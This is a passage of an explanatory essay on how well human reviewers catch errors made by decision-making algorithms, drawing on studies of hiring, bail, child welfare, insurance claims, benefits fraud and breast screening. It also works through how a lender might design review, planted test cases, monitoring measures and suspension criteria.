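The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, despite the warning. Those who decided without a model tended to prefer women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one, which also led the professionals to discriminate against Italians. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

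But the professionals didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a model, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, and its advice did not reduce their bias based on nationality.

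A lender could wrongly conclude from a figure like 55% that reviewers who disagree with the model nearly half the time are independent of it. The generic model still changed which sex reviewers favoured. A small influence on each decision adds up when it always goes in the same direction. The lender would have to compare outcomes across groups to find this influence, because the number of overrides would not reveal it.

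People followed the advice much more in the American experiment than in the European one. The American candidates were equally good, so the advice could settle the choice when participants had little other reason to prefer either one. The European applicants differed in age, income, education and interview score, and the professionals had opinions about all of these. Perhaps people rely on a model most when they have little else to go on, but neither experiment tested that. Adding up numbers is also a poor substitute for a job, so the European results are better evidence of how people respond to advice than of how well they hire.

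### When a person and a model do better together

Both experiments concerned discrimination. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a wider review that covers accuracy on many kinds of task. It pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI's help. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most office use of language models.

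People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

The right comparison depends on what the organisation is allowed to do. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the hospital wants to know whether a model helps the doctor, and on average it did. If a lender may automate refusals and wants to know whether an employee would improve them, it should compare the model alone with the model and employee working together.

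The average also hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments illustrates this well, because it used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
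| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI got 27 of every 100 answers wrong in both tasks. People's changes to its answers produced a net gain of 17 correct answers per 100 in the bird task, but a net loss of four in the hotel review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People who do barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have no good way to tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

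This is bad news for a lender whose model is already more accurate than its staff, and it partly supports Green's conclusion that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms effectively. It also casts doubt on a popular remedy, since neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence made a significant difference on average. A lender still has good reason to obtain explanations, because applicants are entitled to them, but it should not assume that they will help employees catch errors.

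The results varied greatly between experiments, and the features that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of this. Many participants were students or online workers with no experience of the task. In more than 95% of cases, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, so the review contains little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. The standard is also demanding, because an organisation does not always know in advance whether its staff or its model will do better.

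### Overrides in bail courts and child protection

Professionals deciding real cases have shown a similar split. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. Their data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They developed new methods to account for the unknown outcomes of jailed defendants, a problem the New York researchers also faced.

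One study of judges found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than overriding cases at random. The other 10% made overrides that were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm's recommendations. The evidence on what set these judges apart is only suggestive, but they seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

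Taking away every judge's power to override the score would remove the good overrides along with the bad. A court that could identify the best judges in advance could let them override more freely, but defendants might reasonably object that their judge's record determined whether anyone could depart from the score. As with earlier bail research, some judges may also have had legitimate aims besides preventing misconduct.

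Public scrutiny can also make judges follow an algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their normal behaviour soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct among defendants barely changed.

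The economist Albright found a related effect when some bail judges received recommendations and others did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions even though the underlying predictions of risk stayed the same. So the judges seem to have responded to something other than new information about the defendants.

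Albright's explanation is that a mistake does a judge less harm if the judge was following a recommendation. If someone the judge releases then commits a crime, the judge can say that the official tool recommended release. The same reasoning applies to the lender's employee. If she confirms a wrong refusal, she can blame the score, but if she overrides the score and the borrower defaults, the mistake is hers, so she may confirm refusals that she doubts.

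*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, provides the best evidence that reviewers can resist a faulty system. It examined child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether the county should investigate reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The county gave these workers computer-generated risk scores, but a technical fault made some of them wrong. The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been.

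The workers' decisions moved closer to the scores after they started using the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Although they did not know about the fault, they knew what the caller had told them and could look at the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the case.

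The study shows that people given a score don't always defer to it. But it covers one county and an accidental fault that affected only some scores, so it doesn't establish how often workers would catch other errors, or that they were right whenever they disagreed with the tool. These workers may have differed from most of the judges because they had different information, but the two studies also measured different things. This one measured whether people resist a faulty score, while the study of judges measured whether their overrides were better than a working one.

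### Review when there are thousands of cases

Large organisations rarely run experiments on their reviewers, but regulators and journalists have sometimes seen how the review works. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence that more than 30 UK employers gave voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Some of these employers wrongly thought their tools only supported decisions, mostly because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected the candidates themselves.

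Evidence in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* suggests that managers weighed up the candidates who scored well, but often approved the rejection of low scorers without real consideration or did not look at them at all. In one of the regulator's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them.

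This kind of review can catch candidates the tool rated too high, but it hardly ever catches those it rated too low. The employer also gets a misleading impression of the tool's accuracy, because interviews expose unsuitable candidates rated green, while good candidates rated red find work elsewhere and nobody at the company learns of the mistake.

Managers can easily end up reading only the applications that the tool marks green. ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 833 hours. If the tool marks 1,500 candidates green, reading only those takes 125 hours, and the company will probably still fill its vacancies with competent people. The tool saves time mainly because nobody reads the other applications.

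The employers volunteered, and the regulator did not audit them, so the findings cannot show how common the practice is. Employers confident enough to volunteer might have better procedures than the rest. The regulator also did not examine outcomes and could not count how many good candidates the employers lost. The regulator cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals had automated rejections entirely. That is hard to reconcile with the 80% in another survey who said they did not reject without human review, though the two surveys asked different people.

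A health insurer in the United States apparently took even less time over its reviews. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The company's software compared the treatment with the diagnosis and flagged claims that did not match, and a doctor then signed the denials in batches. The figures imply that the doctors spent about

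300,000 × 1.2 = 360,000 seconds,

or 100 hours, on all of them together. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so for these claims the software in effect made the decision.

Cigna disputed the account. It said that the software simply matched codes and was not AI, that it dealt with low-cost tests and procedures, and that patients had already received the treatment. The reported time shows that the doctors did not review the files, but it does not show how many denials were wrong. If the software matched the codes correctly and the policies excluded those treatments, most of the denials could have been right even though the doctors only signed them.

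Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue. As in Mobley, the judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide whether the doctors' review was adequate.

Michigan offers a rare comparison between decisions with and without human involvement. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which looked for differences between claimants' and employers' reports. Until August 2015, the system could find a claimant guilty of fraud without human involvement. The claimant then had to repay the benefit and could owe a penalty of four times that amount.

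The agency later reviewed these findings and reversed about 85% of the 40,195 made by the system alone and about 44% of the 22,589 made with some human involvement. The widely cited figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 automated findings.

An error rate of 44% is terrible, and about 10,000 people in that group were wrongly accused of fraud. But staff may still have caught many of the system's mistakes. Suppose MiDAS flagged 100 people, 85 of them innocent, and staff kept all 15 correct accusations. For 44% of the final accusations to be wrong, staff must have left about 12 innocent people accused (12 of 27 is about 44%) and cleared the other 73.

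That calculation assumes the staff received the same mix of cases that the system handled alone. They may have received cases where the evidence was stronger, or where the claimant had replied to the agency's questions, so the true effect of their involvement could be much smaller. The figures also do not show what the staff did. They are consistent with human review being useful, but also with the agency having relied on it to correct the errors of a system it should never have deployed.

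### Why reviewers miss errors

The simplest reason is that many reviewers have nothing to check the output against. The employee who sees only a score of 580 cannot distinguish this applicant from the next one who scores 580. She could approve both, which amounts to lowering the cut-off, or choose between them at random. However conscientious she is, she cannot tell which one the model misjudged. The professionals in the European experiment had a milder version of this problem, because the researchers gave them the same facts about the applicants that the generic model used.

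Even with the full file, a reviewer can suffer from automation bias. If she sees the score first, she may treat a gap in someone's work history as a bad sign when she would otherwise have ignored it. This can happen even to a diligent reviewer, because a system that is usually right gives her good reason to trust it.

It is hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular mistake. Under the AI Act, overseers are meant to protect people's fundamental rights as well as look for inaccuracy, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that providers and deployers can disagree about what fairness requires in hiring. Without an agreed correct outcome, a court cannot easily tell whether the overseer made a mistake. The paper suggests that expert testimony is, for now, the only practical way to prove automation bias.

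Rare errors are also harder to spot than common ones. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no", and they stop searching sooner.

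If something similar happens with loan files, reviewers will probably miss a larger share of a model's mistakes as the model improves. An employee who confirms 300 refusals a day encounters about nine mistakes if 3% of refusals are wrong. If the supplier improves the model until only 0.3% are wrong, she encounters about one a day. Applicants as a whole are still better off, because the model makes fewer mistakes. But the lender shouldn't assume that a reviewer who caught half of the old model's errors will catch half of the new one's. The size of the effect could be quite different for loan files, because reading a credit file isn't the same task as searching an image.

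Time pressure makes this worse. A reviewer with 96 seconds has to decide which parts of the file to skip, and the system's output is an obvious place to stop. If her employer also measures how many cases she closes, she has another reason to stop there. The managers in the ICO's findings had apparently learned to review everyone but did not have time to.

Finally, people who rely on a system may lose the skill they need to check it. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres had done without AI, some before the centres began using AI to find growths and some after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

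That is a large decline for experienced doctors within a few months. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some or all of it. The doctors may also have been less attentive without the AI rather than less skilled, which would presumably be easier to reverse. If the effect is real, it is a problem for any plan that relies on people to take over when the system fails. The lender's employee might start out judging credit files well and gradually lose that skill because all she does is confirm refusals.

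### When a reviewer adds accuracy

Reviewers seem to improve decisions when they have information or skills that the model lacks and can tell when these matter. The child-welfare workers had the caller's account, and the better judges apparently used information that the algorithm did not have. In the bird experiment, people saw the same photographs as the AI, so they presumably helped by recognising features that it missed.

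A reviewer who has information the model lacks can still make more errors than the model. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 30 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of the 1,000 files contain a hospital letter that the model cannot read. Of those 40 applicants, 15 would have repaid. An employee who approves all 40 corrects 15 mistakes but makes 25 bad loans, so total errors rise from 30 to 40.

A more discerning employee checks whether the illness coincided with the missed payments and whether the applicant has since gone back to work. Only 20 of the 40 files meet both conditions, and 14 of those applicants would have repaid. If she approves only these 20, she corrects 14 mistakes and makes six bad loans, so the total number of mistakes falls to 22. She does better than the other employee, who also had the letters, because she knows which ones matter. If a wrongful refusal does more harm than a bad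 loan, the less discerning employee might still be worth having, but the lender would be paying for many more defaults.

People normally develop this kind of judgment by seeing how their decisions turn out. The professionals in the European study complained that they got no such feedback on their own decisions or the AI's. In lending, the feedback is also lopsided, because the lender finds out (and may tell the employee) when she overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, but nobody finds out when she confirms the refusal of an applicant who would have repaid. An attentive employee who learns only from defaults that follow her overrides will gradually conclude that she should override less, even if most of her mistakes are refusals she should have reversed.

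## How should human review be designed?

A lender controls most of the conditions that lead reviewers to miss errors, so it can design the review to catch more of them.

Suppose the example lender grows until it refuses 3,000 people a month, and 120 of those refusals (4%) are wrong because the applicant would have repaid. Employees review every refusal, which takes 300 hours at six minutes a file. They catch 72 (60%) of the wrong refusals, but they also reverse 144 (5%) of the 2,880 correct ones, and those become bad loans.

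Let R be the harm from a wrong refusal and A the harm from a wrong approval. Before counting labour, the review does more good than harm only if

72 × R > 144 × A,

so a wrong refusal has to be more than twice as bad as a wrong approval. Labour matters less than one might expect. If a bad loan costs 1,000 and an hour of review costs 30, the bad loans cost 144,000 and the reviewers' time costs 9,000.

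Now suppose the lender reviews only the 600 refusals the model was least certain about, and these contain 80 of the 120 errors. With the same accuracy, reviewers correct 48 errors, wrongly reverse 26 of the other 520 refusals, and finish in 60 hours.

| | All 3,000 refusals | The 600 least certain | The other 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Corrected | 72 | 48 | 24 |
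| Bad loans added | 144 | 26 | 118 |
| Hours | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Review pays, before labour, if R is more than | 2 × A | 0.54 × A | 4.9 × A |

A lender that already reviews the 600 borderline files should therefore extend the review to everyone else only if a wrong refusal is at least about five times as bad as a bad loan. This assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on both groups, though borderline files may be harder to judge. But even if reviewers wrongly reversed 10% of the correct borderline refusals, they would approve 52 bad loans while correcting 48 wrong refusals, which is still a better ratio than reviewing everything would give.

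### Which decisions need a reviewer

Mistakes do more harm in some decisions than in others, so before looking at any scores, the lender should consider how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it in time.

| Decision | If it is wrong | Can the lender undo it? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of a small loan | The borrower may default | Partly | A sample, afterwards |
| Refusal of a loan for a new kitchen | The applicant waits or borrows elsewhere | Usually, if she complains | Uncertain cases, before the letter |
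| Refusal of a loan to stop an eviction | The applicant may lose her home | No | Every case, before the letter |
| Demand for early repayment over suspected fraud | An honest borrower may become insolvent | Rarely | A person investigates and decides |

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a similar grading for AI systems that take actions. Low-risk actions can be automatic, a person should confirm medium-risk ones with the evidence in view, and high-risk ones need independent verification. They did not test this grading.

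### Sending the right files to a person

For this lender, the least certain refusals might be those that scored between 560 and 599. Sending these to reviewers also makes errors more common among the cases they see, since 13% of these 600 refusals are wrong, compared with 4% of all refusals. That should help reviewers catch more errors, but they may also reverse more correct refusals. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people also raised more false alarms when targets were more common.

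Routing cases to reviewers by the model's uncertainty misses those where it is confidently wrong. If somebody mistypes an applicant's income, she might score 410 and never reach a reviewer. Strydom (2026), a consultant who advises New Zealand employers, argues in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision* that a tool should not control what triggers its own supervision. The lender could send a file to a person whenever the applicant disputes her data, attaches a document that the model cannot read, or needs the money to keep her home. Suppose these rules pick out 100 of the other 2,400 refusals, including 15 of the 40 errors. In ten hours, reviewers would correct nine of those errors and wrongly reverse about four correct refusals.

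Reviewers may also prefer selective checking. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found it frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and examined how people experienced the work, so they do not show that selective checking catches more errors.

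### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best trial of using AI scores to allocate experts' time is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI scored each scan for cancer risk, and the score determined how many radiologists read it.

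Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe a design in which one radiologist read the scans with a risk score of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, roughly a tenth of all scans. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start but first read each scan without the AI's marks on suspicious areas, which were available only for scores of 8 and above.

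Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the AI procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, without significantly more false positives. It also reduced the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248.

Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the patient, so finding more is not always better. The trial's main test was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The data were compatible with anything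 from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI procedure passed the test, but the trial did not establish that it reduced interval cancers.

Screening found 80.5% of all cancers with AI (338) and 73.8% without it (262). These rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers that screening found, and if some of these were harmless, the percentages overstate the benefit.

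MASAI is good evidence that routing cases by score can shift experts' time from easy cases to hard ones. It is weaker evidence for leaving the lender's other refusals unread, because a radiologist still read every scan in the trial. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the radiologists' judgment independent of the AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the scan to a consensus conference even if neither had flagged it. In that trial, AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, which gives some support to leaving easy cases unread by radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the review that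 reports this result, calculates an average across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

### Before the letter goes out

Whether the lender can undo a refusal depends partly on when the applicant finds out that it was wrong. Strydom gives the example of an AI assistant that decides which callers a law firm will take on. It turns away a woman whose employer dismissed her 80 days ago. New Zealand law gives employees 90 days to raise most such grievances, so after another ten days she needs the employer's consent or an official body's permission to pursue hers. The refusal may end her claim, even though declining an enquiry looks like a minor administrative step that is easy to reverse.

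Where harm is hard to undo, the software should hold the decision until a person has reviewed it. Reviewing the 600 uncertain refusals and the 100 that the other rules pick out takes 70 hours a month, about half of one employee's time, so the lender should usually be able to clear each one within a day or two.

Waiting for a review can also do harm, especially to someone who is already without income. An agency that suspects an overpayment can keep paying the benefit until the review is finished. A lender has no payment to continue, but it can review the most urgent cases first, so that an applicant facing eviction does not wait behind someone borrowing for a new kitchen.

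### The file as well as the score

The reviewer needs the case file as well as the AI's score, but an explanation of the score may not help her. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

The lender should therefore make the explanation easy to check. If the model deducted points for three missed payments, the screen could show their dates and amounts beside any letter from the applicant. The employee could then see within seconds that all three fell during a hospital stay. A chart of factor weights would show her what the model did, but she would still have to find the evidence herself.

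She should also know how often the system is wrong, and for which people. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of the people warned about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who got no warning. A warning is easy to give, but someone who knows that a system makes mistakes can still fail to recognise one. A loan officer would probably find "the model often underrates people who have recently changed jobs" more useful than "the model can make mistakes".

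### The reviewer's own answer first

To reduce automation bias, the lender can hide the score until the reviewer has recorded whether she would lend and why. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two experiments to test whether it matters if people see an AI's assessment before or after giving their own judgment. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged whether each defendant was guilty. They also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI, that was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment first. The participants were members of the public,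 so it is uncertain how far the result applies to trained officials.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, ran a larger test with 240 trainee teachers in China. Two of the three groups got AI advice on how to handle 12 classroom situations, and the advice was misleading in half of them. In those six, the odds of a right answer were 1.91 times as high for trainees who answered before seeing the advice as for those who saw it first. For example, if 40% of those who saw the advice first had been right, about 56% of those who answered first would have been.

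When the advice was good, answering before seeing it made no statistically significant difference. But the estimated effect was slightly harmful, and Yan notes that the study was not designed to show that the two orders were equally good. If 70% of trainees were right when they saw good advice first, the results are compatible with anything from 58% to 73% for those who answered first.

This uncertainty matters to a lender because its model is wrong much less often than the advice in Yan's experiment. Suppose answering first raises the share of errors that reviewers catch from 40% to 56%, but also raises the share of correct refusals they reverse from 5% to 6%. If they review all 3,000 refusals, they correct 19 more errors and make 29 more bad loans. Among the 600 uncertain refusals, they correct 13 more errors and make five more bad loans. Asking reviewers to answer first is therefore most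 useful where the model is often wrong.

The method does not always work. *AI Watchdog* mentions a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three such prompts failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. People also tend to dislike the most effective prompts, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A reviewer who tires of the form could start typing the same sentence every time.

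Another approach is to count the reviewer's answer as an independent vote. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person and an AI each decide alone, and a tiebreaker settles any disagreement. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when the people were no more accurate than chance.

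For the lender, a second employee would read only the 74 files on which the first disagreed with the model. If she were equally accurate and judged independently, she would support 29 of the 48 right reversals and only one of the 26 wrong ones. The lender would correct 19 fewer errors but make almost no bad loans, for about seven more hours of work. In practice, she would probably repeat more of the first employee's mistakes than this. The procedure therefore suits lenders that worry about defaults better than agencies that worry about leaving someone without food.

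Whatever the procedure, the lender should keep the reviewer's first answer, her final answer and a reason in her own words, as Kasneci and Kasneci recommend. A reason such as "Missed payments match hospital dates, back at work since July" is enough and takes a few seconds to write. The Australian government, in its guidance *Accountability*, also asks agencies to consider what records they will keep of a decision-maker's reasoning.

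### Time and authority to refuse

The labour figures suggest that lenders often spend too little on reviewers' time. If reviewers spent 12 minutes instead of six on each of the 600 files, the extra 60 hours would cost 1,800. The change would pay for itself if it prevented two of the 26 bad loans, even if it corrected no other errors.

The length of a reviewer's shift matters too. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, reports a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes. Reading a loan file is slower and more varied, so the limit should be different,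 but 300 files a day is plainly too many.

A timer that stops the reviewer from clicking "confirm" for two minutes would probably not achieve much, because the reviewer could just wait. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists a forced delay among several measures that failed to stop people from missing rare targets.

Reviewers are more likely to use their authority if reversing a refusal is as easy as confirming it, so the lender should require an equally short reason for either decision. The lender should also not treat each default as the reviewer's failure. In the example, it expects 26 of her 74 reversals to end in default, so one default is almost no evidence about her judgment.

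### A different person for appeals

After the review of the 600 uncertain files, 72 wrong refusals remain. A reviewer has read and confirmed 32 of them, and nobody has read the other 40. If one of the 32 applicants appeals, the lender should not send her file back to the employee who confirmed the refusal.

The evidence for this step is indirect. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a computer program's prediction. Only a minority changed their answers. The program was wrong about a third of the time, which may explain some of their reluctance, but people may also defend an answer once they have committed to it. This is a drawback of asking reviewers to answer first, and a reason to give appeals to someone who has no earlier answer to defend.

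The appeals officer should read the applicant's argument before seeing the score and the first reviewer's reason, and should be able to grant the loan. She also needs a way to question the rule behind the decision. If five applicants in a month win their appeals because hospital stays caused their missed payments, the credit committee should reconsider how the model treats missed payments, since most people with the same problem will not have appealed.

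### The decisions nobody reviewed

Strydom recommends checking a sample of the cases that no person saw, weighted towards rejections, because mistakes there otherwise stay hidden.

The lender might draw 100 of its 2,400 other refusals at random each month and have an experienced employee spend 20 minutes on each, which would take about 33 hours. About 1.7% of these refusals are wrong, so a month's sample would typically contain one or two errors and might easily contain none. Over six months, the lender could expect about ten errors among 600 files, though chance could make it four or sixteen. Six months of samples would therefore be enough to detect a large rise in the error rate, but not a small one. Reviewers should not know which files belong to the sample.

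An expert's second reading also cannot prove that a refused applicant would have repaid, whereas in breast screening a missed cancer usually becomes apparent later. The lender could approve a few refused applicants at random and see whether they repay, but with these numbers 13 of every 15 loans to the uncertain group would go bad, which would be expensive for the lender and harmful to the borrowers. Where privacy law allows it, checking refused applicants' later credit records would be cheaper. Some will have borrowed elsewhere and repaid, though they may be better risks than those whom every lender refused.

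### Planted test cases

Airports can directly measure how well people catch rare problems. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then notifies the screener that it was a test.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at one European airport took across four years. The higher a screener's test score, the more likely they were to catch people whom the airport had sent through with real prohibited items, with the odds rising by nearly 50% for each standard deviation. But screeners caught planted images more often than real items, partly because some planted images look artificial, so the score overstates how many real threats they would find.

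The lender could do the same with copies of old applications it knows were wrongly refused, so that no real applicant's case depends on the result. It should also include correct refusals. The airport system recorded only whether screeners caught the planted items, and by that measure a loan reviewer who reversed every refusal would get a perfect score.

A few tests are not enough to measure one screener's performance reliably. Buser and colleagues found that it took roughly 100 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Where consequences such as compulsory retraining depend on the score, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

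If the lender plants 30 wrong refusals a month among three reviewers, each reviewer gets ten and would take almost two years to reach 214. The team as a whole will have 90 results after a quarter, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. The lender should therefore use individual results for training and the team's result to decide whether the review works.

Planted cases may also help reviewers find more real errors. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained one. In a later experiment with two target letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. A lender that plants only mistyped incomes may therefore train its reviewers to find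 little else. It could instead plant cases from successful appeals, which contain mistakes the system has actually made.

Planted wrong refusals also correct some of the lopsided feedback in lending, because they show the employee mistakes she made by confirming a refusal.

### Reading the measures together

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, and it sets limits on how good the review can be. Let o be the share of refusals that reviewers override and e the share that are wrong. Even if every override is right, the share of errors they correct cannot exceed

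o ÷ e.

If employees override 0.5% of the 3,000 refusals, or 15 cases, they correct at most 12.5% of the 120 errors. When the override rate o is larger than the error rate e, some overrides must be wrong. In the review of all 3,000 refusals, employees override 216, but only 120 refusals are wrong, so at least 96 overrides are mistakes.

A real example is RisCanvi, which officials in Catalonia use to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Suppose it rates one prisoner in ten as high risk. Then 8.2% of all prisoners get a high rating and do not reoffend, and officials could have corrected at most 39% of those ratings. Many of these ratings may still have been reasonable, because a high rating does not mean that someone is certain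 to reoffend.

An override rate close to the error rate does not prove that the review is good. In the review of the 600 uncertain files, 13.3% of refusals are wrong and employees override 12.3%, which looks almost ideal. Yet they miss 32 errors and make 26 bad loans. The lender needs several measures because each one can mislead in a different way:

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
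|---|---|---|
| Override rate against error rate | Far below or far above the error rate | The two can match when the wrong cases are overridden |
| Catch rate on planted errors | A fall over a whole quarter | Planted errors may be easier than real ones |
| Wrong reversals of planted correct refusals | A rise after new training or targets | Few correct refusals may be close calls |
| Review time | Many files closed in seconds, or a fall as the queue grows | An open file is not necessarily one that somebody is reading |
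| Share of appeals that succeed | A rise, or many successes for one reason | People with good cases may not appeal |
| Errors in the sample of unread refusals | More than chance would explain | The second reader also misses some |

The lender should compare these figures between groups of applicants as well.

Comparing appeal results with the catch rate on planted errors can help locate a problem. If the share of appeals that succeed doubles while the catch rate stays the same, the model may have developed a fault that the planted cases do not contain. If the catch rate also falls, the problem may be with the reviewers, perhaps because they have too many files.

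### When to suspend the system

The lender should decide in advance what results will stop automatic refusals. For example, the researchers in the MASAI trial planned a safety check after 80,000 women had joined and required a detection rate above three cancers per 1,000 women. The rate in the AI group was 6.1, so the trial continued.

The number of errors that stops a system has to allow for chance. Six is a reasonable limit for the lender's monthly sample of 100 unread refusals. If the true error rate were still 1.7%, the sample would contain six or more errors less than 1% of the time. If the rate rose to 6%, it would do so in more than half of all months. A limit of three would often stop the system when its error rate had not changed.

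The lender could suspend automatic refusals if any of these things happened:

- The monthly sample contains six or more errors.
- The team catches fewer than 40% of planted errors over a quarter, which means that the review no longer offers the protection the lender is relying on.
- The supplier changes the model without notice, or the lender can no longer tell which version produced a score.
- Wrong refusals fall much more heavily on one group, and nobody can explain why.
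- One fault affects many applicants, such as a data feed that records paid debts as unpaid. The lender shouldn't wait for a monthly figure in this case.

A growing queue is a reason to slow the system down. If reviewers cannot finish the uncertain files in the time allowed, the lender should hold the letters or hire more reviewers instead of giving each file less time.

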